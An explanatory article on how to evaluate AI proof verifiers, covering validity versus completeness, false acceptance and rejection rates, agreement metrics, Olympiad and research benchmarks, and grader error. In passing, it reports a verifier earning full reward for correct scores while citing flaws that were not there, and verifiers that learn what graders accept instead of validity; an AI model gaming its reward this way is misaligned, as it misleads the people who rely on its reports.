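# How to test whether an AI proof verifier tracks mathematical correctness

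## What a proof verifier decides, and what it means for it to be right

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a theorem from definitions, axioms and results already established. Traditionally, people such as examiners, journal referees and seminar colleagues have checked proofs. An AI verifier is a language model, or a system built on one, that reads a proof and returns a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", or a grade. Demand for verifiers has grown because language models now produce proofs quickly, while experts still read them slowly. The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, warns of AI arguments that are "difficult to distinguish from correct mathematical proofs" (summarised in The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*). An AI verifier is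 supposed to make that distinction. Developers mostly test verifiers by comparing their verdicts with those of human graders, and what this test can miss depends on what "correct" means.

### Two kinds of proof and two kinds of checker

The proofs in journals and exam scripts are informal proofs, written in a mixture of ordinary prose and symbols. They leave many steps implicit, as DeDeo and Duede (2026) observe in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, and rely on the reader to supply them. A formal proof is a derivation in a fixed logical language that spells out every dependency from axioms to conclusion, so that a conventional program called a formal checker can check it mechanically. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a small body of code called the kernel does the final checking. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts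 "fuzzy and statistical" AI models with Lean's "formalistic, hyper-literal and remorseless" checker.

An AI verifier has no such rulebook. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a problem and a candidate solution, sometimes with a reference solution and a marking scheme. The model must find the errors and give a single grade from 0 to 7 that reflects two separate properties, the solution's correctness and its completeness.

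One use of AI verifiers is to grade proofs in benchmarks. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* that many Olympiad problems have no short answer to check against a key, and that even when there is one, a correct answer can come from flawed reasoning. Their *ProofAutoGrader* has Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro grade a candidate proof, given the problem, a reference solution and grading guidelines. For their main results, they still had human experts grade the proofs.

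Developers also use verifiers in training. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek used a verifier's score as the reward for a model learning to write proofs.

Proof verifiers can also screen papers for errors. Google offered its Paper Assistant Tool to authors submitting to STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reports that authors opted in for more than 80% of the submitted papers. In one paper, the tool found a bug that made the proof "entirely incorrect" and that the authors had missed for months. It also reported some problems that did not exist, which the authors could filter out because they were experts. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) has since offered the tool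 on condition that the feedback stays private to authors and plays no part in review, and *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues) extends the offer to ICLR 2027. So far, the tool helps authors before submission and does not determine whether a paper is accepted.

Screening can also mean searching a large set for the few items worth an expert's time. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, describes a project that used AI to screen 700 conjectures marked "open" in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Human experts then evaluated what passed the screening. The project classified 13 conjectures as addressed, five by seemingly new AI solutions and eight by solutions already in the literature.

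### Four questions inside one verdict

Take the theorem that, for any integer n, if n² is even then n is even. Here are three attempts to prove it.

(a) *The full proof.* Suppose n is odd. Then n = 2k + 1 for some integer k, so n² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, which is odd. An odd number therefore never has an even square, so if n² is even, n is even.

(b) *The converse argument.* Suppose n is even. Then n = 2k for some integer k, so n² = 4k² = 2(2k²), which is even. Therefore, if n² is even, n is even.

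(c) *The abridged proof.* Suppose n is odd. The square of an odd number is odd, so n² is odd. Therefore, if n² is even, n is even.

The full proof shows "if P then Q" by proving its contrapositive, "if not Q then not P", which is logically equivalent. The converse argument only shows "if Q then P", which is not equivalent to the original claim. A verdict of "correct" on any of the three might answer any of four questions.

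| | Is the theorem true? | Is the argument valid? | Does it prove the theorem asked for? | Is it complete enough for its readers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Full proof | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (b) Converse argument | Yes | No | No, only the converse | Does not arise |
| (c) Abridged proof | Yes | Yes | Yes | Graders may differ |

All three attempts are at the same true theorem, so a verifier that only checked whether the theorem was true would accept them all. DeDeo and Duede give an example of a bad argument for a true statement, Euclid's theorem that there is no largest prime. Suppose N is the largest prime. Multiply together all the numbers up to N and add one, to get M. No number up to N (apart from 1) divides M. Therefore M is prime, and it is larger than N, a contradiction. Euclid's theorem can be proved in Lean, but that has no bearing on whether this argument works. DeDeo and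 Duede hold that it fails at "therefore M is prime", and the step does fail as a general inference. For example, if N is 5, then M is 121, which no number from 2 to 5 divides but which equals 11 × 11.

An argument is valid when every step follows from the hypotheses, from earlier steps, or from results that its readers may take as known. This is often easy to judge, but the Euclid example is less clear-cut than DeDeo and Duede allow. A charitable reader could reply that the argument has already assumed that no prime exceeds N. If M were composite, it would have a prime factor no greater than N, which the argument's previous sentence has ruled out. So M's primality does follow under the assumption, and the flaw is a missing line. Two competent graders could label this text differently without either making a mathematical mistake.

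The converse argument is clearly invalid, because the same pattern would "prove" that every even number is divisible by 4: suppose n = 4k; then n = 2(2k), which is even; therefore, if n is even, 4 divides n. This conclusion is false, since 6 is even but not divisible by 4.

Without its last sentence, though, the converse argument is a flawless proof of a different theorem. A verifier therefore needs to check separately whether an argument proves what the problem asked. Course notes from Stanford University list the "converse fallacy" among common errors in proofs, and *Differences in Students' Beliefs and Knowledge Regarding Mathematical Proof* cites earlier studies in which inexperienced provers often accepted a proof of the converse. In research, the mismatch can also arise because the problem itself is unclear. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how an AI system proved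 one version of a problem that was vaguely worded on the public website. It was unclear whether Erdős had meant that version. Forum participants then identified the version they thought he had intended, and the claim to have solved the problem was then based on a second, stronger argument.

Graders have the most latitude in judging completeness. Every sentence of the abridged proof is true and the conclusion follows. It omits only the algebra that shows odd numbers have odd squares. A research paper could leave that algebra out, but in a first course on proofs it is nearly the whole exercise. Suppose a grader gives the proof 6 out of 7. One judging prompt in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) passes any solution worth 5 points or more, so it would count the proof as correct. The main analysis in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026)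 would count it as incorrect, because it accepts only a 7 on the two datasets with point scores. Luong and colleagues would grade it "Almost". Shao and colleagues give 0.5 to sound proofs with "minor errors or omitted details", so a proof with a gap and a proof with a small false step can get the same grade.

The instructions to the model also change what counts as an acceptable proof. A prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) gives credit for intermediate claims only if the proof justifies them, which would count against the abridged proof. *QED-Nano* (2026) evaluates five grader prompts and describes them as emphasising different "evaluation ideologies".

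Gaps are a separate difficulty, because every reader of an informal proof has to fill some of them. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, describe how people checking a proof construct small subproofs and tend to judge the original correct if their expanded version is. An AI verifier can take this too far. When Naik and colleagues looked at flawed proofs that models had passed, they found cases where the model had invented a central missing justification without noting that it was missing, and others where it had repeated the faulty reasoning and endorsed it. One of their remedies was a prompt that tells the model to repair the proof, then reject the original if the repair was non-trivial. The abridged proof passes that test because its repair is one line of algebra, while the converse argument fails because repairing it means writing a new proof.

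### False acceptance and false rejection

A verifier can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is a verdict of "correct" on an invalid proof, such as the converse argument. A false rejection is a verdict of "incorrect" on a valid proof, such as the full proof. The false acceptance rate is the share of invalid proofs that the verifier accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of valid proofs that it rejects.

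A verifier's error rate depends on which proofs it is computed over. Suppose a test set holds 60 valid and 40 invalid proofs, and the verifier accepts 54 of the valid ones and 10 of the invalid ones. Its false rejection rate is 6/60, or 10%, and its false acceptance rate is 10/40, or 25%. For a user who sees only the accepted proofs, the error rate is 10/64, or about 16%. This last rate would change with the mix of valid and invalid proofs, even if the verifier stayed the same.

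Neither error rate means much alone, because a verifier can lower one while raising the other. A program that accepts every proof never rejects a correct one. Naik and colleagues found that one strict prompt brought false acceptances close to zero for most models but made them reject more correct proofs.

Papers name these errors inconsistently. Shao and colleagues call accepting a bad proof a false positive, while Naik and colleagues call it a false negative because they treat finding a flaw as the positive result. The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" avoid this ambiguity.

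A developer should decide how to grade the abridged proof before counting the verifier's errors. If the standard is validity, rejecting the proof is a false rejection, since no step in it is false. A developer can reasonably require more detail, but should then label completeness separately. Otherwise a difference in taste will appear in the results as a mathematical error.

### What it means to track the truth

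An error rate measures how often a verifier is wrong on one collection of proofs. It doesn't show what the verdicts depend on, which determines whether the verifier tracks the truth. A verifier tracks the truth if its verdict changes when a proof's validity changes but the style and the graders' opinion stay fixed, and stays the same when only the style or the graders' opinion changes.

Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, quote the philosopher Jeremy Avigad, for whom judging an informal proof correct amounts to judging that a formal derivation exists. On his account, a reader's thinking is reliable insofar as it "track[s] the correspondence" between proof and derivation. Avigad had human readers in mind, but the condition doesn't require the reader to be human. Weatherall and Wolfson argue that formal correctness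 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof's value, though they grant that correct informal proofs can generally be made formally correct. Their dispute with Avigad is therefore mostly about what proofs are good for, while a verifier only has to decide whether a proof is valid.

The three attempts at the theorem on even squares illustrate the definition. The full proof and the converse argument have a similar layout and tone and reach the same true conclusion, but a truth-tracking verifier accepts the full proof and rejects the converse argument. Its verdict on the full proof should not change if someone rewrites the proof in clumsy English and replaces k with another letter. The verifier should also reject the converse argument even if every grader on a panel mistakenly accepts it, because their approval does not make it valid.

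Human readers do not always meet this condition. Selden and Selden gave eight undergraduates four student-written arguments for a single true theorem, only one of which was a proof. The students tended to focus on surface features, and some attached importance to errors in an extraneous passage of the first argument, which had no effect on whether the argument worked. Eight students are a small sample, and professional mathematicians are presumably much better at this. Still, the study shows that a reader's verdict can depend on something other than validity, and a model trained on such verdicts could learn to do the same.

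### Where the labels come from

To compute either error rate, someone has to know which proofs are valid. For most informal proofs, people have to judge this, and their verdicts become the reference labels, which a developer treats as correct when scoring the verifier. Naik and colleagues say that grading by human experts gives them the "ground truth validity" of each proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness is hard to establish for research-level problems without expert review. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an expert review in which thirty referees assessed 39 submissions, with two or three assigned to each, and calls their judgements subjective.

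The difficulty is plainest in the rule by which Shao and colleagues first trained their verifier. If the expert's score for a proof is s and the verifier's score is s′, then, provided its output has the right format, the verifier earns a reward of

1 − |s′ − s|.

This formula does not include the proof's validity. If the expert has mistakenly given the converse argument a 1, the verifier gets the full reward for also giving it a 1 and nothing for giving it a 0. Shao and colleagues found a related weakness. On a flawed proof, the verifier could get the full reward for the right score while citing flaws that were not there. They added a second model, also trained on experts' ratings, to check the cited flaws.

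A rule like this rewards correctness where the experts are right, but it also rewards any mistake or preference they share. A verifier can therefore score highly against human labels either by tracking validity or by having learned what people accept. Both kinds of verifier give the same verdict on every proof the graders judged correctly, but the one that tracks validity scores lower on the proofs they got wrong.

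## Measuring agreement with human graders

To validate an AI verifier, developers usually choose problems, have language models write proofs, write a marking scheme, ask experts to grade the proofs, run the verifier on the same proofs, and compute how closely its grades match the experts'. The choices developers make in these steps can change the agreement score as much as the verifier does, so the score is hard to interpret without knowing those choices.

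### Building a graded set of proofs

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) describes ProofBench, a dataset of 435 graded proofs. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one proof for each of 145 problems. The problems came from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the undergraduate Putnam competition.

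Other teams chose their proofs differently. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, reworded 272 university-level problems to make memorised solutions less useful, then collected more than 1,300 proofs from five models. Luong and colleagues assembled IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 graded proofs with roughly equal numbers in each of four grades. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, selected for difficult cases by running a small model several times on each candidate proof and favouring proofs on which its verdicts varied between runs. The 888 proofs they kept are called VerifierBench. A verifier will probably score lower on these than on an ordinary batch of model output, so its score is hard to compare with a score on ProofBench.

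In *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) used proofs from the public instead of generating their own. They had published ten research-level number theory problems and received 228 submissions, most of them probably written with AI.

The next step is to write a marking scheme, which lists the parts of a proof that earn points. One problem in ProofBench asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. Its scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for a counting argument, 2 for deducing that two neighbouring coefficients are zero, and 2 for proving that this rules out a full set of distinct real roots. If the last part is flawed, the proof can earn at most 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from reference solutions known to be correct, and the experts judged about 85% of the schemes to be reasonable and of high quality.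 Graders used the schemes as a guide, so a valid proof that took another route could still get full marks.

GPT-5.2 Pro drafted the rubrics for QEDBench, and experts then revised them. GPT-5.2 Pro was also one of the verifiers under test. Gonzalez and colleagues found that verifiers barely favoured proofs written by models from their own family, but this does not show whether a model finds it easier to apply a rubric that it drafted.

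Five experts graded ProofBench after a calibration phase. More than one expert graded 41% of the proofs, and their grades were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. They settled disagreements by discussion. Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two annotators grade them. The annotators gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within a point 85% of the time. When two experts differ by more than a point on one proof in eight, as in ProofBench, no verifier can match both of them on every proof.

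For QEDBench, 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading. Two graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. For VerifierBench, experts with PhD-level training read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation. Separating them avoids some of the confusion between gaps and false steps that a single grade creates.

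The Ramanujan Challenge reviewers were mathematicians who knew the problems and their proofs, and a separate expert reviewed code written in Lean. Except when judging the Lean code, they also read AI-written summaries of the submissions, and they used OpenAI's coding agent Codex for parts of the checking, so their verdicts are not fully independent of AI judgement.

| Study | Proofs scored | Who set the labels | What the verifier saw besides the problem and proof | Models tested as verifiers |
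|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 435, competition level | Five experts; more than one for 41% of proofs | Reference solution, marking scheme, both or neither | o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o |
| Luong and colleagues | Proofs for 60 Olympiad-style problems | Human experts | Reference solution and grading guidelines | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | Over 1,300, university level | 48 experts; two per problem where possible | A rubric for the problem | GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Grok 4, Qwen 2.5 Max, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick |
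| Naik and colleagues | Three existing Olympiad-level sets, including ProofBench | The experts who graded those sets | Nothing | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models |
| Kong and colleagues | 888, undergraduate and doctoral-exam level | Experts with PhD-level training | Nothing | Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| Ospanov and colleagues | 48, Olympiad level | Two annotators | Reference solution and marking scheme, or neither | 14 models, including Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
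| Sorani and colleagues | 137 proofs and 120 sets of code, research level | Mathematicians who knew the problems, and a Lean expert | AI-written summaries and code checks, or neither | Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna |

### Turning the comparison into a number

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of proofs on which the verifier's verdict matches the reference label. It can be badly misleading when most of the proofs are valid. Take a set of 100 proofs with these results:

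| | Experts: valid | Experts: invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier: correct | 88 | 8 | 96 |
| Verifier: incorrect | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The verifier agrees with the experts on 90 of the 100 proofs (88 valid and 2 invalid), so its accuracy is 90%. But it accepts 8 of the 10 invalid proofs, a false acceptance rate of 80%. A program that accepted every proof would also be 90% accurate. The accuracy of always giving the most common label is called the majority-class baseline, and any report of accuracy should always include it.

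Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that could arise by chance. If p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected from two graders who gave out the same numbers of each verdict at random, then

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here the experts accept 90% and the verifier accepts 96%, so pₑ = 0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.868. Then κ = (0.90 − 0.868) / 0.132, or about 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

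Balanced measures give valid and invalid proofs equal weight, however many there are of each. Let a be the share of valid proofs that the verifier accepts and r the share of invalid proofs that it rejects. Balanced accuracy is the ordinary average, (a + r)/2. Balanced F1, as Kong and colleagues define it, is the harmonic mean, 2ar/(a + r), which falls sharply if either share is low. In the example, a is 0.978 and r is 0.2, so balanced accuracy is 59% and balanced F1 is 33%. The program that accepts everything has a balanced accuracy of 50% and a balanced F1 of 0%.

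Grades from 0 to 7 need other measures. Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the verifier's grade and the expert's, ignoring its direction. Bias is the average gap with its sign kept, so a positive bias means that the verifier is too generous. Quadratic weighted kappa extends Cohen's kappa to ordered grades by penalising large gaps more:

QWK = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²/49.

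Oᵢⱼ is the number of proofs that the expert scored i and the verifier scored j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance. The 49 is 7², the square of the largest possible gap between the two scores, so one seven-point mistake weighs as much as 49 one-point mistakes.

Mean absolute error and quadratic weighted kappa can rank verifiers in opposite orders. Suppose experts give five proofs a 0 and five a 7. Verifier A gives the bad proofs a 1 and the good ones a 6. Verifier B matches the experts on nine proofs but gives one bad proof a 7. B has the lower mean absolute error (0.7 against 1.0), but A has the higher quadratic weighted kappa (about 0.95 against 0.80). For a user whose main worry is false acceptance, A is the better verifier despite its higher mean absolute error.

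### Results on Olympiad proofs

ProofBench's clearest finding is that a verifier's accuracy depends on which documents it sees. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, o3 had a mean absolute error of 0.964 points on a scale that goes up to 7. With neither, its error rose to 1.680, and GPT-4o's was 3.0. Five of the six models did best with the marking scheme alone, though for some the margin over having both documents was small. The reference solution alone hardly helped DeepSeek-R1, whose error was 2.74 with it and 2.84 with neither document. The marking scheme alone reduced that error to 1.30.

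Ma and colleagues then built ProofGrader, which gives a strong reasoning model both documents and combines the grades from several runs. Its error was 0.926. Newer models have since replaced all six models in this comparison, so the specific error figures are out of date. The dependence on a marking scheme matters more, because nobody writes one for a new theorem.

An error of 0.926 does not measure how often the verifier passes a bad proof. Experts' grades were low overall, and even the strongest proof-writing models scored 6 or more on fewer than 30% of the problems, so a verifier could do fairly well on average by grading the many weak proofs roughly right. A single run of o3 with both documents came within a point of the expert grade only 76.5% of the time, compared with 87.5% between experts.

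Luong and colleagues report high correlations between their automatic grader and human experts across a variety of public models. If each model's score is a total over many proofs, the correlation can be high even when the grader misjudges individual proofs, because overly generous and overly harsh grades can cancel out. Such a grader may be good enough to rank models on a leaderboard but not to check a particular proof. Luong and colleagues call their grader a reasonable proxy for experts, but not yet a perfect substitute.

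In the most recent Olympiad results, Ospanov and colleagues set a minimum quadratic weighted kappa of 0.70, following a guideline for automated scoring in education. Their two annotators reached 0.76 with each other, but none of the 14 models reached 0.70 with the experts, even with a reference solution and marking scheme. Without these documents, the best model reached only 0.53. Some of the smaller models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did better without them than with them, apparently because they could not follow the reference solution. The set has only 48 solutions to six problems, so small differences between models should not carry much weight.

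Naik and colleagues, by contrast, gave their models neither document and found balanced accuracies from 76.6% for the small open model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their models did quite well under the same conditions in which Ospanov and colleagues saw performance collapse. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Naik and colleagues ask only whether a proof is correct, while Ospanov and colleagues ask for one of eight grades, on solutions where each planted error is meant to lower the grade by a set number of points. A verifier can reliably tell a complete proof from a broken one and still give the broken one 5 points when it should get 2.

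Naik and colleagues also measured self-consistency, the share of proofs on which a model gives the same verdict three times in a row. The small models trailed the frontier models by up to 25% on this measure. Qwen3.5-35B's self-consistency on ProofBench rose from 76.8% to 92.0%, and its balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, when the researchers ran a panel of specialised prompts and accepted a proof only if at least 8 of 12 calls accepted it. Self-consistency is useful, but it is not evidence of correctness, since a program that accepts every proof is perfectly self-consistent.

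### Results on university and research mathematics

QEDBench shows how accuracy can hide false acceptance. Gonzalez and colleagues count a proof as passing if it scores at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by that standard the experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of the proofs that the experts had failed. These figures imply that the model agreed with the experts on about 74% of proofs, an accuracy that might look tolerable if reported without the false acceptance rate.

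A verifier can come close to the experts' pass rate and still misjudge many proofs. DeepSeek-V3 came closest, passing 72.2% of proofs compared with the experts' 67.7%. In a batch of 1,000 proofs with the same mix, its published error rates imply that it would reject about 83 of the 677 proofs the experts would pass and accept about 128 of the 323 they would fail. It would disagree with the experts on about 211 proofs but pass only about 45 more than they would, 722 in total, because the wrong rejections offset most of the wrong acceptances.

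The best verifier overall, GPT-5.2 Pro, had a mean absolute error of 0.13, equivalent to about 0.9 points on a 0–7 scale, which is close to ProofGrader's error. Yet it passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, so a verifier with an average error of that size can still accept many proofs that experts reject. ProofGrader's own false acceptance rate could be quite different, because the proofs and grading scales differ.

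Gonzalez and colleagues also found that switching to a stricter rubric barely changed how well GPT-5.2 Pro matched the experts. Ma and colleagues found a large effect of marking schemes on ProofBench, but they compared having a scheme with having none. Having a detailed rubric may therefore help a great deal, even if it matters little which one is used.

The best balanced F1 on VerifierBench is 65.1, from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This score covers explanations as well as verdicts. A second model compares the verifier's explanation with the experts' analysis and withholds credit if the verifier rejected a proof for the wrong reasons. On verdicts alone, GPT-5.5 scored highest at 76.0, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 74.1. The stricter scoring lowered the share of invalid proofs counted as properly rejected by an average of 12.3 points. So the verifiers rejected a fair number of invalid proofs without finding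 what was wrong with them, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the explanations to repair the proofs.

Kong and colleagues also report a larger gap between small and frontier models than Naik and colleagues do, mostly because of the metric. In Kong and colleagues' results, the open model gpt-oss-120b had a balanced F1 of 55.0 on verdicts, 21 points behind GPT-5.5, whereas Naik and colleagues put small models only about 10 points behind the frontier. The open model accepts 95.2% of valid proofs and rejects 38.7% of invalid ones, which is a balanced accuracy of 67%. GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy is 76%, so the gap on this metric is about 9 points, close to what Naik and colleagues found. The gap is larger in balanced F1 because that metric gives a lower score when the two rates are far apart, as they are for the open model.

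The Ramanujan Challenge results for research-level work include both kappa and the majority-class baseline, which is the agreement a grader would get by always giving the most common verdict. The human reviewers gave one of three verdicts: correct, partial or major issues. On proofs in ordinary prose, the AI graders agreed with them 66.2% of the time, compared with a baseline of 39.4%, and kappa was 0.50. On supporting code, agreement and the baseline were both 54.2%, but kappa was 0.26, so the AI graders' verdicts still carried some information.

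Sorani and colleagues then added a pipeline that runs the code, summarises the code and the prose separately, and compares the two summaries. Agreement rose to 63.3% on code and fell slightly to the same figure on prose, where kappa also fell, to 0.46. False positives on prose fell from 7.1% to 4.9% of all verdicts. The false acceptance rate is instead a share of the proofs that deserved rejection. At most 39.4% of the proofs were correct, because no verdict was more common than that, so at least 60.6% were not. The false acceptance rate on prose before the pipeline was therefore at most 7.1/60.6, or about 12%. For code without the pipeline, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 52%.

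### Which way verifiers err

In most of these studies, verifiers are too generous. On ProofBench, all six models over-graded when they had neither document, by 0.9 to 2.6 points on average. Naik and colleagues found that small models were weaker than frontier models almost entirely because they accepted more invalid proofs. On average, their false acceptance rate was 13.3 percentage points higher, while their false rejection rate was only 1.1 percentage points higher. Frontier models can be lenient too. On VerifierBench, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of invalid ones, about the same as gpt-oss-120b.

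GPT-5.5, by contrast, wrongly accepted 112 proofs on VerifierBench and wrongly rejected 95. Kong and colleagues attribute all but one of those rejections to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission as a serious error. They also analysed 91 proofs of doctoral-exam problems separately, and GPT-5.5 accepted only 53% of the valid ones. A mathematician using it on problems at that level would have to dismiss many false alarms.

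Whether a model grades above or below human experts can also depend on the field. In combinatorics, Gonzalez and colleagues found that Llama 4 Maverick graded 0.36 above the experts on the 0–1 scale and Qwen 2.5 Max 0.30 above. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 graded about 0.15 below them. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that human experts accept standard steps in contour integration without a full derivation, while the models deduct marks when the derivation is missing. If so, part of the gap in complex analysis comes from disagreement about how complete a proof must be rather than whether it is valid.

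The same model can grade generously or harshly depending on how it is run. The strict prompt that made Naik and colleagues' models reject more correct proofs cut the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 by 27.3%. In the study by Ospanov and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B over-graded by 1.73 points when it gave a grade directly. When it had to argue for each possible grade and then rate the arguments, it under-graded by 0.98 points, although its agreement with the experts improved from 0.33 to 0.57. DeepSeek-V4-Flash under-graded with both methods. A false acceptance rate therefore applies only to the model, prompt, documents and rule for combining runs that were tested, and changing any of these requires a new measurement.

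## What agreement scores cannot show

Graders make mistakes, so an agreement score compares a verifier with an imperfect standard. A developer who knows how often the graders are wrong can calculate part of the correction. The rest depends on whether the verifier and the graders are wrong about the same proofs, which the developer cannot determine from the verdicts alone.

### When the reference labels contain mistakes

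Let v be the share of proofs on which the verifier is wrong, and g the share on which the graders are wrong. Assume for now that each rate is the same for valid and invalid proofs, and that the mistakes are independent: when the graders get a proof wrong, the verifier is no more likely than usual to get it wrong too. With only two possible verdicts, the verifier and the graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the expected agreement is

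A = (1 − v)(1 − g) + vg.

If the graders are wrong on 10% of proofs, a perfect verifier agrees with them on only 90%. A verifier that is wrong on 5% of proofs, independently of the graders, agrees with them on 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 86%. A verifier that copies the graders gets the highest agreement score, 100%, even though it is the least accurate of the three, being right on only 90% of proofs.

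If the mistakes really are independent and g is known, the formula can be solved for the verifier's error rate:

v = (1 − g − A)/(1 − 2g).

For an agreement of 86%, the formula gives the correct error rate of 5%. For the copying verifier, it gives −12.5%, which is impossible, so the independence assumption must be false. But the formula gives a negative rate only when agreement is above 1 − g. A verifier can share many of the graders' mistakes and still score well below that if it makes enough others of its own.

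If v and g are the error rates of the verifier and the graders, and s is the share of proofs on which both are wrong, then the agreement rate is A = 1 − v − g + 2s, whether or not their errors are independent. With 86% agreement and graders who are wrong 10% of the time, v = 4% + 2s. Since s can be anything from 0 to 10%, the verifier's true error rate could be anywhere from 4% to 24%. In general, it can differ from the observed disagreement rate by up to g in either direction.

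Grader mistakes distort the false acceptance rate even more when most proofs are valid. Suppose a set has 800 valid and 200 invalid proofs, the graders mislabel 10% of each, and the verifier is perfect. The graders call 260 proofs invalid, 180 correctly and 80 by mistake. The verifier accepts those 80, so its measured false acceptance rate is 80/260, or 31%, when the true rate is zero. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) describes the same effect in medicine, where a computer's diagnoses look worse than they are if the physician's diagnosis counts as correct. Expert mistakes could therefore account for some of the 38% that Gonzalez and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2 Pro, but they would account for all of it only if the experts had rejected about 15% of the valid proofs.

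Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, but its value still depends on the share of proofs that are valid, as Walter and Irwig (1988) point out in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*. Two assessors who are each wrong on 5% of proofs, independently of each other, agree on 90.5% of proofs whatever that share is. Their kappa is 0.81 if half the proofs are valid, but only 0.45 if 95% are.

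Grader mistakes that are independent of the verifier's make a good verifier look worse than it is, while mistakes that the two share make any verifier look better than it is. A developer who sees only the score can't tell which effect is larger.

### Two worlds with the same verdicts

Suppose several human and AI assessors judge 1,000 proofs, and all of them accept the same 600 and reject the other 400. At least two different situations could produce these verdicts.

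Every verdict could be right. But 50 of the 600 accepted proofs could also be invalid without any of the assessors having noticed, perhaps because all 50 use a lemma that textbooks usually state without a condition it needs.

| | Sound world | Flawed world |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between any two assessors | 100% | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy of every assessor | 100% | 95% |
| False acceptance rate | 0% | 50/450, or 11.1% |
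| Share of accepted proofs that are invalid | 0% | 50/600, or 8.3% |

No statistic computed from the verdicts can distinguish these worlds, because the verdicts are the same in both. This applies to kappa, correlations, and any measure invented later. Adding more proofs or more assessors does not help if the new assessors overlook the same flaw.

In the flawed world, a verifier that notices the missing condition and rejects the 50 proofs would be the only assessor with a perfect record. Yet it would agree with the graders on only 95% of proofs, while a verifier that copies them would agree on 100%. The developer can use the disagreements to find which proofs to check. But somebody has to read those proofs to determine who is right, because in the sound world an overly strict verifier could reject 50 valid proofs and produce exactly the same table.

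Agreement can still be useful evidence if a developer has good reasons, from outside the table of verdicts, to think that the flawed world is unlikely. For example, the same graders may have caught nearly every error of this sort in proofs whose status was already known.

### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

Medical statisticians have long had a similar problem, because doctors often cannot be certain whether a patient has a disease. One response is a latent class model, which treats the true status of each case as a hidden variable and estimates it from the pattern of agreement between several tests or observers. Such a model could estimate a proof verifier's accuracy without trusted labels, but the estimate would depend on assumptions about how the verifiers' errors are related.

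Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced an influential version. One of their examples, which Walter and Irwig describe, had five anaesthetists rate the same patients' fitness for surgery. Applied to proofs, the method would work like this:

1. Guess which proofs are valid, for instance by majority vote.
2. Estimate each assessor's false acceptance and false rejection rates as if the guesses were right.
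3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each proof is valid, giving more weight to the assessors who seem more reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

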